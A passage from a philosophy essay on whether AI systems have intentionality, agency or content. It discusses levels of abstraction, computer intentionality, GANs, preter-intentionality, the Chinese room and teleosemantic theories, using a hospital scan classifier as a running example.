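Sullins's criterion also depends on the difference between being *forced* to speak of a robot's intentions and finding it natural to do so. He notes that people easily anthropomorphize robots, so finding it natural shows very little. Whether we are forced depends on what else we know. A patient may have no better way to predict a nursing robot than to suppose that it means to look after her, while an engineer with access to the program may have several better ways. Sullins would say that they are using different levels of abstraction, an idea he got from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

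### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose a "mind-less morality" in which one need not ask whether an agent has mental states or free will. They first fix a *level of abstraction*, the set of features of a system (*observables*) to take into account. At a given level, something is an agent if it is *interactive* (a stimulus changes its state), *autonomous* (its state can change without a stimulus), and *adaptable* (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

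Suppose the hospital buys a new version of its classifier, which also sorts waiting scans by urgency. At two every morning, the software adjusts its parameters using corrections that senior doctors entered the day before, and re-sorts the list. The radiologist knows nothing about this and sees only the scans, the boxes and the list. The developers can see everything inside the program.

| | Radiologist's level | Developers' level |
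|---|---|---|
| Observables | Scans, boxes and the order of the list | The same, plus the parameters, the clock, the corrections and the code |
| Interactive? | Yes: a new scan produces a box | Yes: a new scan changes the values in memory |
| Autonomous? | Yes: the order changes overnight with no visible cause | No: a signal from the clock starts each update |
| Adaptable? | Yes: a scan with a box on Monday has none on Friday | No: the parameters are part of the state, and the same code governs every change |
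| An agent? | Yes | No |

The machine is the same in both columns. The original classifier would not be an agent even at the radiologist's level, because its parameters stay fixed after training and the same scan would always get the same result.

Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on the observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. If the hospital's threshold is that no scan with *p* above 0.9 may wait longer than a day, the program is evil if it leaves even one such scan for two days. Calling the program evil does not mean it is to blame, since Floridi and Sanders treat an agent's morality separately from its responsibility.

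One objection to the table is that people can decide whether the classifier counts as an agent by choosing the radiologist's level of description, where it does, or the developers', where it doesn't. Gunkel argues, in Redaelli's account, that the method therefore lacks the objectivity it has in mathematics, because the choice of criteria depends on a prior ethical decision about who belongs to the moral community. He also points out that Sullins uses the same method as Floridi and Sanders but arrives at different criteria. Sullins requires intentionality, which they leave out.

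Floridi and Sanders have a partial defence. Once someone has stated a level, the verdict is no longer a matter of taste, and anyone can check the entries in the table. Stating the level is also better than switching between levels without noticing. But doing so shows only what follows from each choice, and the hospital can't use that to decide which column to use when a patient has been harmed.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* gives the designer's view a special role. It imagines agents controlled by tables, only some of which can change. At the designer's level, it argues, an agent whose table cannot change is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Johnson goes further and holds that levels which separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to the debate about moral agency. She and Keith Miller answered Floridi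 and Sanders directly in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008). Redaelli reports Johnson and Miller's view that even fairly independent systems remain extensions of human activity and agency.

Johnson also chooses a level, but she gives a reason. If we disconnect computers from the people who make them, we may come to believe that technology develops by its own logic, and then we are less likely to intervene. This is a good reason to consider designers whenever we ask who could have prevented a harm. It's a weaker reason to deny that a machine could ever be an agent, because a belief can have bad effects and still be true.

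Verbeek and Johnson both use the concept of intentionality to bring technologies within ethics. If Floridi and Sanders are right about mindless morality, a program can fall within ethics without intentionality, so the ethical importance of AI systems is no evidence that they have it. Verbeek objects that Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency exclude too much, since obstetric ultrasound fails them yet contributes to moral decisions. Even if he is right, this shows only that ethics must consider more than agents.

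### "Computer intentionality" as a tool for designers

Johnson hoped that attention to the makers of computer systems would lead to better designs. *Value sensitive design*, which tries to build moral values into technologies from the start, has the same aim. It works most easily when designers can tell how their choices will affect what a system does. Mykhailov (2023), in *Philosophical Inquiry into Computer Intentionality*, argues that machine learning blurs the causal link between programmers and the behaviour of their programs. He introduces "computer intentionality" as a concept for evaluating algorithms where this link is blurred.

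Mykhailov takes seriously the change that Johnson dismisses, but "causal" seems the wrong word for what has weakened. Training is an entirely causal process, and if the developers had chosen different scans, they would have got different parameters. They have lost the ability to foresee the result, and with it some of their control.

Suppose the hospital wants the classifier to work equally well on scans from every make of scanner. The developers can collect scans from all the makes, add a penalty for unequal error rates, test each make separately, and keep checking after installation, but they can't write that value into the program as a simple instruction. The term "computer intentionality" may be a useful reminder to do these things, because a program can acquire tendencies that nobody chose. But it explains little until we know what it attributes to the program. If it means function in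 Johnson's sense, it refers back to the purposes from which the program has departed. If it means something the program has apart from those purposes, that claim needs an argument beyond the difficulty of predicting what the program will do, since the weather is hard to predict too.

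## What machine learning adds to the case

Unpredictable behaviour is weak evidence that an AI system has an intentionality of its own. Mykhailov and Nicola Liberati offered a different argument in a paper published online in 2022. They think Husserl's account of objects already attributes a kind of activity to every object, and that computers, especially those that learn, make this activity easier to see. By "intentionality" they mean directedness, which they picture as an arrow between a subject and an object, and they make the unusual claim that some of these arrows start from the object.

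### Husserl's apple

Suppose a woman walks into a kitchen where an apple lies on a table. Before she decides to look for anything, something round and red stands out from the brown wood, and she feels like taking a bite. Husserl used the term *passive synthesis* for the way experience takes on this kind of order without a deliberate act. Mykhailov and Liberati treat passive synthesis as something the apple does. In their account, the apple "constitutes itself" as a red object and tempts her, so the relation runs from the apple to the woman.

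They also use Husserl's idea of a *horizon*, which is roughly what belongs to an experience beyond the part that is directly given. The apple's *inner horizon* includes its far side and its taste, which she can't perceive without turning the apple round or biting it. Its *outer horizon* includes the table and the other things nearby, which make it different for her from an apple on a branch. Mykhailov and Liberati say that the apple produces both horizons by itself, by linking itself to the table and by always having more to offer than she has yet seen. They compare the outer horizon to Verbeek's view that an artefact works only within a network of other artefacts, and the inner one to Ihde's multistability.

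This is a doubtful use of Husserl. "Passive" means that the woman does nothing deliberate, but it doesn't follow that the apple does something instead. Digestion, too, happens without anyone deciding it, and nobody thinks the food performs it. The horizons also depend on her. A wax apple has the same inner horizon as a real one for a visitor who mistakes it for real, because he expects it to taste like an apple, even though it doesn't. Someone who had never come across apples wouldn't expect that taste from either.

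Mykhailov and Liberati could be wrong about apples, however, and still have noticed something about computers.

### From source code to a running program

They apply the outer horizon to programs written in C++, a common programming language. Making such a program takes four stages. Suppose a programmer at the classifier's developers wants a box to appear whenever *p* is above 0.9:

1. She writes this instruction in C++, which people can read. Mykhailov and Liberati regard the source code as her intentionality in material form.
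2. Other programs translate it. A *compiler* turns the instruction into simpler ones, and a *linker* connects it to code from elsewhere, such as the routine that draws boxes.
3. The result is *machine code*, which directly controls the computer's processor.
4. The computer runs the machine code, and a box appears on the screen for someone to see and respond to.

The programmer takes part only in the first stage. Mykhailov and Liberati conclude that the program connects itself to the other programs it needs, as the apple connects itself to the table, and that we shouldn't attribute these connections to the programmer. They recognize that people also wrote the compiler but think it operates autonomously once it exists.

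But a compiler translates by fixed rules. Its rule for "if", for example, produces one instruction to compare two numbers and another to skip ahead when the comparison fails. Compilers often rearrange code to make it faster, but only in ways that preserve what the language says the program must do. "Autonomously" therefore means little more than that nobody intervenes during the process, which is also true of a music box once it has been wound.

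The linker is a better example than they suggest. If the source code contains the name "drawBox", the linker finds the routine with that name and fills in its address. The name picks out the routine, in a way that an apple doesn't pick out a table. But the linker only matches strings of characters, and the name stands for that routine because programmers gave the routine that name, which makes this a good case of derived intentionality.

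### A generator and a discriminator

Mykhailov and Liberati's example of an inner horizon is a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a method that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Developers train two neural networks together. Suppose that they want pictures of apples and have collected thousands of photographs. The *generator*, G, turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture, G(z). The *discriminator*, D, turns any picture *x* into a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that *x* is one of the photographs and not something G produced. A single quantity scores them both:

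V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, which the first term takes over the photographs and the second over the random inputs. The logarithms are natural ones. Training adjusts D's parameters to raise V, and G's parameters to lower it. Two cases show how this works, if we assume for simplicity that D gives the same number to every photograph and the same number to every generated picture:

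| | D(x) | D(G(z)) | log D(x) | log(1 − D(G(z))) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D tells the pictures apart well | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.105 | −0.223 | about −0.33 |
| D can't tell them apart | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | about −1.39 |

V can't rise above 0, so −0.33 is a good score for the discriminator. The second value is −log 4, and Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the process would ideally end there. For any generator, the best possible discriminator gives each picture the value p_data/(p_data + p_g), where p_data is the picture's probability among the photographs and p_g is its probability among the generator's pictures. A picture three times as probable among the photographs as among the generator's pictures should get 0.75. Once the two distributions are identical, every picture should get 0.5.

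In practice, the software alternates between shifting D's parameters slightly, using a batch of photographs and a batch of generated pictures, and shifting G's, using fresh random numbers. Early in training, D rejects nearly everything that G produces. If D(G(z)) rises from 0.01 to 0.02, log(1 − D(G(z))) changes by only about 0.01, which gives the software a weak signal for adjusting G. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which changes by about 0.69 over the same step.

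The proof also assumes that G and D could be any functions. Real training adjusts the parameters of particular networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the results then don't apply. For instance, a generator may turn many different lists of random numbers into the same picture of a red apple.

### Where would directedness lie?

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Counterfeiters, however, know what a banknote is and want to spend their fakes. During training, the generator receives random numbers, never a photograph of an apple, and its parameters change according to how small changes in its pictures would affect the discriminator's output.

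The discriminator does receive the photographs, but training scores it only on whether it can tell which of two sources a picture came from. If every photograph happened to have a thin grey border, the discriminator would do very well for a while by responding to the border. If training reached its theoretical end, the discriminator would output 0.5 for every picture it was trained to judge, whether or not the picture showed an apple. It is hard to see how a network that responds to all these pictures in the same way could be directed at apples in particular.

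The formula doesn't mention apples either. If the photographs showed pears, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 would still give −0.33. The developers introduced apples by choosing the photographs, and people recognise apples in the pictures.

The generator's parameters after training are a more promising place to look. They carry a lot of information about how apples look in photographs, and if anything in the process is about apples, they probably are. Whether carrying information is enough for aboutness depends on one's theory of content. Directedness in Verbeek's sense is easier to find. If all the training photographs came from supermarket advertisements, the generator would produce glossy apples and hardly any bruised ones, and people who used it often might come to expect apples to look like that.

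Mykhailov and Liberati stress that GANs learn *unsupervised*, without examples that people have labelled, and so depend less on their designers. This is true, but the software automatically labels each picture as a photograph or a generated one, and people choose the photographs and the formula. Mykhailov and Liberati also argue that the millions of parameters and connections in such a system always make it more than its programmers and users perceive, and they take this to be its inner horizon.

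Hidden complexity isn't directedness, though. A beach has more grains of sand than anyone can take in, but it isn't directed at anything. The parameters are also hidden in a different way from the far side of an apple. Developers can print out every parameter but have difficulty understanding them. Someone who looks at a generated picture has no expectations about the four-millionth parameter, so it hardly belongs to the horizon of her experience in Husserl's sense.

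Their argument applies to apples as well as to computers. Mykhailov and Liberati accept this, and explain in a note that they are interested in what digital technologies share with other objects. Peterson's example of the Matterhorn, meant as an objection to Verbeek, would not count against their view, because a mountain has a far side and attracts climbers. Their position is consistent, but "technological intentionality" no longer refers to anything special about technology. They say only that the activity of objects becomes "more prominent" in computers.

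Learning might be the feature that apples lack. Johnson would disagree, since she holds that a program learns as its makers programmed it to learn, but we don't need to accept her view to doubt this. A footpath also changes in response to people walking on it. Unlike the footpath's changes, training has an objective. That difference is important, but people supply the objective, so it supports a claim about function and not yet one about intentionality that starts from the machine.

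### Do language models help the argument?

Mykhailov and Liberati's paper appeared before the release of ChatGPT. In *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, Mykhailov (2025) admits that postphenomenologists still lack a systematic approach to AI, especially to large language models.

The outer horizon seems to fit language models better than it fits C++. What a model computes for a word depends on the words before it, so it processes "shadow" differently after "lung scan" than after "sundial", though nobody wrote a rule for this. Many chatbots can also use other programs, for example by running a search and using the results to decide what to search for next. A linker connects a program only to what its source code names, but no programmer wrote down that particular search. The idea that a program "links itself" to others therefore fits these chatbots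 best, if it fits any program.

Unlike the compiler, which applied rules that people had written for each translation, a language model makes selections of its own, and they usually suit the subject. This is a better reason to credit it with directedness than anything in the argument about apples, though it doesn't depend on Husserl's horizons. The model does compute its probabilities by fixed rules of arithmetic, but if that ruled out directedness, it might rule it out for the brain too, since the brain may also work by fixed rules at some level.

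Philosophers disagree about whether language models understand text. Mykhailov's editorial introduces a paper by Soraj Hongladarom and Auriane van der Vaeren, who regard language models as "hermeneutic agents" that interpret and understand text in their own way. Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, argues that systems like ChatGPT take part in communication without understanding any of it, and that people use the outputs to create information for themselves.

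Directedness in Verbeek's sense doesn't depend on which of them is right. In another paper in the collection, Stefania Matei compares chatbots with encyclopedias. An encyclopedia gives every reader the same article about a war, but a chatbot may adapt its account to what it has stored about the person asking. Two people can therefore come to understand the same war differently, although nobody at the company chose either account. Ultrasound scanners also select what to show, but they respond to the same property of the body whoever is looking. So even if language models understand nothing, they are a stronger case of selecting and presenting than most of the devices Verbeek began with.

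### Redaelli's intentionality gap

If nobody at the company chose what the chatbot told either person, it's unclear whose intentions the two accounts express. Redaelli calls this kind of problem the *intentionality gap* and attributes it to two trends. AI systems are becoming more autonomous, which makes it harder to hold people responsible for what the systems do. The systems' results are also becoming harder to trace, as developers move away from "good old-fashioned AI", in which programs followed rules that people had written. An old-fashioned program might have marked any round shadow wider than eight millimetres, and its developers could have named the doctor who suggested that figure, whereas the developers of the scan classifier can point only to the data and the training.

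The first trend concerns whom we can blame and the second concerns what we can explain, and either can occur without the other. We understand how an old landmine works, but it may be impossible to find anyone to hold responsible for it. Conversely, a hospital could accept full liability in advance for a program that nobody can explain.

Neither trend shows that the machine has an intentionality of its own. We may fail to trace an output to human intentions because our records are incomplete or because we stopped looking, just as a rumour has a source even if nobody can trace it. In some cases there may be no human intention to find, as when a classifier responds to a scanner's grain. The output then has a cause that nobody intended, but we still need a further reason to think that this cause is a second intentionality.

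People also had trouble attributing intention to computer pictures before generative AI. *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* discusses AARON, a picture-making program that the painter Harold Cohen wrote and revised over several decades. Cohen found that AARON's prints raised few doubts about intention as long as the images were complex, even though no one had worked on them by hand. In 2009 he simplified the images, making the shapes larger and flatter, and a gap opened between what the prints could mean and what anyone had intended by them. Machine learning has probably widened such gaps.

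### Preter-intentionality

Redaelli proposes to describe the behaviour of generative AI as *preter-intentional*, from the Latin *praeter*, "beyond". In Italian criminal law, a man who means only to hit someone but kills him commits a preter-intentional homicide, because his blow caused a death he didn't want. Redaelli thinks that AI systems are similar in one respect, since their behaviour has its causal origin in human intentions but goes beyond them. He prefers this term to Verbeek's "composite intentionality", a concept he had earlier extended to responsibility, because "composite" still encourages people to think that the machine has intentions to act.

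He insists that the surplus isn't merely an unintended consequence, because programmers who want original pictures from a GAN deliberately create the difference between what they had in mind and what the system produces. He rejects Johnson's talk of risk for the same reason.

This is a fair description of image generators, but it fits the legal model badly. The programmers want to be surprised, whereas the attacker didn't want the death, which is partly why the law has a special word for his crime. Redaelli has therefore borrowed his term from a kind of case that he himself distinguishes from generative AI.

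We can repair this by distinguishing between intending a surprising picture and intending what it contains. Redaelli's own example is Midjourney, a program that makes images from short descriptions. Suppose a user asks it for a lighthouse in a storm, and the picture includes a small rowing boat. People intended the picture to be surprising, but nobody intended it to include the boat. People can also often foresee the kind of result they will get, even if not the particular one. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence has social consequences, but who pays the price?* (2023) makes this point about harm, arguing that developers can predict the types of consequence generative AI may have for society even though it is designed to produce the unforeseen.

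The boat presumably appeared because many pictures of storms in the training data had boats in them, and the random numbers happened to lead to one. Calling the boat "preter-intentional" adds nothing to this explanation. I would call the word a label, though it can be useful for ruling out explanations that involve someone's decision to include a boat.

The concept of preter-intentionality would be more useful if it picked out a distinct class of systems. Redaelli suggests that it does, because other technologies merely turn out to have effects that nobody planned, whereas in AI this surplus is "congenital". On this view, Midjourney would be preter-intentional in the full sense, but the mobile phone, which changed youth culture by accident, wouldn't. However, a kaleidoscope would also count. Its maker wants patterns that nobody has chosen, and it produces a new one at every turn, yet we don't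 say that it has an intentionality that goes beyond its maker's. The scan classifier, by contrast, fits poorly. Its developers didn't want to be surprised, and if it marks healthy lungs, this looks like the merely unintended consequence that Redaelli wanted to exclude.

He introduces the new term to avoid suggesting that machines have intentions, but some of his wording still suggests it. He writes of intelligent systems that act in accordance with their own decisions, and of an AI intentionality that "incorporates and transcends" the human kind. If "incorporates and transcends" means only that the outputs depend on human intentions but are not fully determined by them, a critic of technological intentionality could accept the claim and object only to the word "intentionality".

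The legal comparison may be more helpful for questions of blame. The attacker can't escape responsibility for the death by saying he meant only to hit his victim, and developers shouldn't be able to escape it so easily either. Redaelli mentions the legal question but leaves it aside.

### Intention in the finished work

Redaelli ties AI systems to the people who make and use them, while Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee, who write about art and design, want to separate the two. They distinguish *intendere*, the process of intending, from *intentio*, the intention that an audience finds in the finished work. They argue that if we judge art by its results, the artist's intention is irrelevant, and a picture can have *intentio* without *intendere*. They call this "unintentional intentionality".

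They admit that people set a self-driving car's overall goal, such as a destination, which the system breaks down into smaller decisions. But they think a system that makes art lacks even this connection to people, because art needs no goal outside itself. When the system also uses random processes, they regard its work as fully independent of human creativity.

The argument about randomness is mistaken, because randomness does not give a machine intentions. If a random number determines that a picture contains a boat, then no person chose the boat, and neither did the program.

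Machine learning still leaves many choices to people. In 2018, a portrait that three French students had made with a GAN, using borrowed code, went to auction at Christie's. People had written the code, collected the training pictures, and chosen which result to show. *Not "what", but "where is creativity?"* (Celis Bueno, Chow and Popowicz, 2024) would place the creativity in the relations between all these people, tools and institutions, not in the user or the algorithm alone. That seems to describe the portrait better than treating the program as fully independent, though it doesn't establish whether the program has any intentionality.

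*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* reviews research suggesting that people normally see art as the result of deliberate choices. In one study it cites, participants were about as willing to call paintings art when robots made them as when people did, but they were much less willing to call the robots artists. This partly supports the claim by Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee that an audience can find intention in the work alone, since people can accept a work as art without crediting its maker. But it also suggests that what people know about the maker affects whether they see intention in the work.

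When Cohen made AARON's shapes larger and flatter, his prints looked less convincingly intentional, although he had simplified them on purpose. The impression of intention changed with the style of the prints and was a poor guide to how much intention had gone into them.

Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee could answer that they are talking only about the impression of purpose, and that art requires nothing more. They may be right about art, but an intention that exists in a work only because viewers recognise it there is at best derived. Someone who mistakes a piece of driftwood for a carving may still admire it after learning that the sea shaped it, but will stop thinking that somebody meant it to look that way.

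## Whether a trained model's states are about anything

John Searle argued that a computer's answers, however sensible they look, have only the meaning that people read into them. They would then be like driftwood that looks carved. His argument concerns intentionality in the sense of aboutness, and it is still an open question whether the scan classifier has it.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program is never enough for intentionality. He imagined himself locked in a room while people outside passed him cards with Chinese characters, which he can't read. An English rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of those he receives. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are exchanging messages with a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that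 a computer running the rulebook as a program would do only what he does, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either, at least not because of the program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a more general version, which Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they deal with symbols only by their shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents (semantics).
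3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

The room is meant to support the third premise. If Searle is right, a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality.

Searle was responding to Roger Schank's team at Yale, who had written programs by hand to answer questions about simple stories. His Chinese room thought experiment also applies to a language model. The man in the room would look up a list of numbers for each token, multiply and add as the parameters require, and choose the next token. Producing a single sentence would take him longer than a lifetime, and he would learn no Chinese from doing it.

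Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Ned Block and David Cole think this case would be more like two people in one head, one of whom knows only English and the other only Chinese. Searle's ignorance of Chinese can't rule out this strange-sounding possibility, because it is evidence only about him.

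Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man as more digits, which mean nothing to him. Jerry Fodor thought this showed only that a man in a room is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, so some other link might work.

David Chalmers criticized the argument with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is false because someone following a recipe uses real flour. A running program is also a physical process, and its symbols might get their content from the causes and effects of that process.

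So the argument is convincing against the claim that a program's formal structure fixes what its symbols are about, but it doesn't show that a program with a particular history and causes has no content. It also depends on whether the man *knows* what the symbols mean, and Daniel Dennett complained that Searle had confused having meaning with being conscious of it. Searle later seems to have held that original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. That requirement would exclude the classifier, but it is a further premise that the argument doesn't establish.

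### Information without error

Fred Dretske tried to explain aboutness in terms of information. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, and it did so before anyone existed to notice. Likewise, a high *p* carries information about tumours whether or not a radiologist looks at the screen.

Information of this kind is too common to be aboutness, since every effect carries information about its causes. It also can't account for mistakes. Suppose old scars also raise *p*. A high *p* is then correlated with the presence of a tumour or a scar. If it is about whatever it is correlated with, it is about "a tumour or a scar", and the classifier is right every time it marks a scar. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

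Fodor's solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to 1987, was *asymmetric dependency*. Roughly, a state is about tumours if scars cause it only because tumours do, and not the other way round. This doesn't help much with the classifier, because if a scar and a tumour produce the same grey pattern, any change to the parameters that stopped one from raising *p* would stop the other too. Scars may raise *p* now only because tumours appeared in the training data, but that is a dependence on the past, and Slater explains in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Fodor's dependencies are not historical.

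Dretske did appeal to the past. He thought that a state has genuine content if natural selection or learning gave it the function of carrying a certain piece of information. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't add, because people do the adding with them. He would have regarded most AI states as like counterfeit money, which can look perfect but has the wrong origin. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his theory would apparently allow content in an artificial system that got the right history by learning. The classifier did learn, so it is at least a candidate.

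Slater argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Suppose, for example, that the classifier's training patches included no scars. When training ended, a scar would already have raised *p* if anyone had presented one. Training therefore produced a state linked to both tumours and scars, and that link alone gives no reason to call a high *p* for a scar a mistake. If the developers had included scars labelled "no tumour", training would have penalised each high *p* for a scar. The penalty would have set a standard, which a correlation doesn't do, and we could then say that training was working against the high *p*.

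### What training selects

Ruth Millikan based her theory of content on the kind of function found in biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Pumping is its function because animals have hearts today partly as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A heart therefore fails if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently.

Teleological theories of mental content make the content of a mental representation depend at least partly on functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. On these theories, a representation is in error when something has failed to perform its function. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, considers this explanation of error an advantage, but adds that the theories are controversial because they make the content of present thoughts depend on history.

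Millikan also distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer, which *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains with a monkey's call. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means. Suppose the call makes them climb the nearest tree, and this has helped monkeys survive only when a leopard was near. The call then means there is a leopard. If a shadow startles a monkey into calling when there is no leopard, the call is false.

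Training may do for the classifier what natural selection did for the monkeys. The definition of function requires only that a thing's past effects explain why it is still there. The classifier's parameters satisfy this definition because they have their present values as a result of adjustments that were kept for lowering the penalty. Training adjusts a single set of numbers instead of selecting among classifiers that reproduce, but many supporters of the definition accept learning in an individual as well as evolution in a species.

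It's harder to decide which effect training selected for. There are at least three candidates for what a high *p* is about:

| A high *p* is about | Reason to think so | A high *p* is an error when |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of grey values | The parameters respond to this pattern | The pattern is absent, which would require a malfunction |
| Whatever radiologists label "tumour" | The penalty compared *p* with their labels | Radiologists would have labelled the patch "no tumour" |
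| A tumour | Most of the labels were correct | The patch shows something else, such as a scar |

The first candidate makes error almost impossible. The choice between the other two depends on cases where the radiologists were wrong. If all of them overlooked a certain kind of tumour, the training data would label it "no tumour", and training would push *p* down for it. A low *p* for such a tumour would then count as a success in training, even though missing the tumour would be disastrous for the patient. So where labels and tumours differ, the history of selection supports the view that *p* is about the labels.

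The developers could have taken their labels from biopsies, in which a pathologist examines the tissue. Training would then have penalised a high *p* for a harmless scar, even one that would have fooled every radiologist. On a theory like Millikan's, what the classifier represents therefore depends partly on how the developers obtained the labels, which we can find out without looking inside the program.

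This also matters for the second clinic, which bought the program to find scars. If training fixes the content, a high *p* for a scar is an error at both clinics, even though it is useful to the second. If the consumers fix the content, as Millikan's analysis of the monkeys suggests, the content may change once the new use is established. But the consumers at the clinic are people who interpret the boxes, so content that comes from them looks derived again. A supporter of machine content therefore has a better case if they argue that training fixes the content.

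The fact that people chose the labels and the penalty doesn't show that training, too, gives the program only derived content. Suppose a trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at pictures of tumours by rewarding it with grain. The trainer chose what the pigeon should learn, but the pigeon will still distinguish the pictures after he has left and forgotten about it. A better objection is that the pigeon wants the grain, whereas a low penalty does the classifier no good. Whether that matters depends on whether a function has to benefit the thing that has it. The definition based on past effects doesn't mention benefit, but our confidence that hearts have functions may come from knowing that animals need them.

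### Removing the human parts of the theory

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550 out of 1,000 and rejects her for a mortgage. The program is a neural network, and its input is a list of about 100,000 numbers taken from Lucie's finances and social media. Lucie asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but they don't answer her question. With different training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

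Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should explain the content of AI systems externalistically, by the systems' relations to things outside them. But they think existing externalist theories are too centred on human beings. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, for example, a name refers, roughly, to the person who first received it, because each later speaker intends to use it as the previous speaker did. SmartCredit presumably has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever would look for a more abstract relation that includes the human one as a special case, and ask whether SmartCredit stands in that relation to high-risk borrowers. Their initial view is that it does, because of its causal history.

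It's sensible to ask which parts of a theory are there only because philosophers had people in mind, but some of those parts may be essential. If we remove everything that machines lack, machines will satisfy what remains, and we will have learned nothing about them. Cappelen and Dever recognise that the process needs guidance, and suggest "interpreter-centric knowledge-maximization", which roughly means preferring the theory that gives interpreters the most knowledge. A sceptic will object that if the right theory depends on what interpreters can learn, SmartCredit's content may not be as independent of them as it seemed. One could reply that interpreters only help us to choose the theory, which then makes the content depend on causal history alone.

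Philosophers also disagree about whether Kripke's chains extend to chatbots. Steffen Koch holds that a chatbot's names refer because chains of communication connect them to the people who wrote the training data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects that view and argues that the names refer derivatively, because of the intentions behind the chatbot's design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think the outputs have no literal meaning, also deny that we can simply assume a model defers to other speakers.

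SmartCredit has the same problem with labels as the scan classifier. Its training data were old cases that human assessors had scored. Lucie's score of 550 is therefore linked most directly to what an assessor would have said about her, and only indirectly to whether she would repay the loan. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from her neighbourhood, an unfairly low score might accurately predict the one they would have given her.

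### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a language model's states could be about anything outside language. Their question updates one that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word leads only to other words, never to things like trees or hamburgers. A language model works with *vectors* (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, but this relates vectors only to one another.

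Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call "grounding" and argue that the important one is *referential grounding*, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents. A connection to a picture isn't enough, because the picture also has to be about something. They therefore conclude that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, which counts against the robot reply to Searle.

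They combine the two kinds of theory already applied to the classifier. They think it is no obstacle that the causal connection is indirect, running through the people who wrote the training data, because most people have never been near enriched uranium either and can still have thoughts about it.

Function is harder to establish. Predicting the next token gives a model's states a function that concerns only text, but later training on people's ratings may add another. In the simplest version, judges pick the more accurate of two answers to the same question, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable and the other less so. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training selects internal states because they help to produce true answers, and so gives those states the function of tracking facts. On this view, a confident false answer is a failure to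 perform that function, and such mistakes don't count against the model's having content, because only something with content can be mistaken.

Grindrod objects that such a marginal stage of training can't determine whether a model has intentionality, since it isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem right to reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, because some simple organisms have states with content.

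They have more trouble with the judges, who can only prefer the answer they believe is accurate. If all the judges share a misconception, training will favour answers that repeat it, just as the classifier's training favoured the radiologists' oversights. The problem is smaller when software checks the answers, for example by running code the model has written, because the result then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, whether code works is a very different subject from tumours.

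The appeal to history also has an odd consequence. Suppose a computer fills an untrained model with random numbers that happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers to the same questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the random model's states would be about nothing, because nothing selected them, though even a little further training would start to give them functions. This distinction wouldn't help an engineer predict what the two models will do. History explains why the trained model performs well, but it's less clear that it explains what either model does next.

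*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything or know what they mean. If they're right, a model's states can be correct or incorrect regardless of how anyone interprets them, which is much less than understanding but more than Searle allowed.

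### Looking inside

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction can sometimes give a model's states functions that relate to the world beyond text. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation may predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Researchers have two main ways of testing whether a particular model does this.

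The first is to use a *probe*, a small program for detecting a feature from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Suppose we want to know whether the scan classifier registers which of two firms, A or B, made the scanner. We record the activations for many scans whose maker we know and fit a formula that separates the two groups. If the formula is right much more often than chance on new scans, the activations contain information about the maker.

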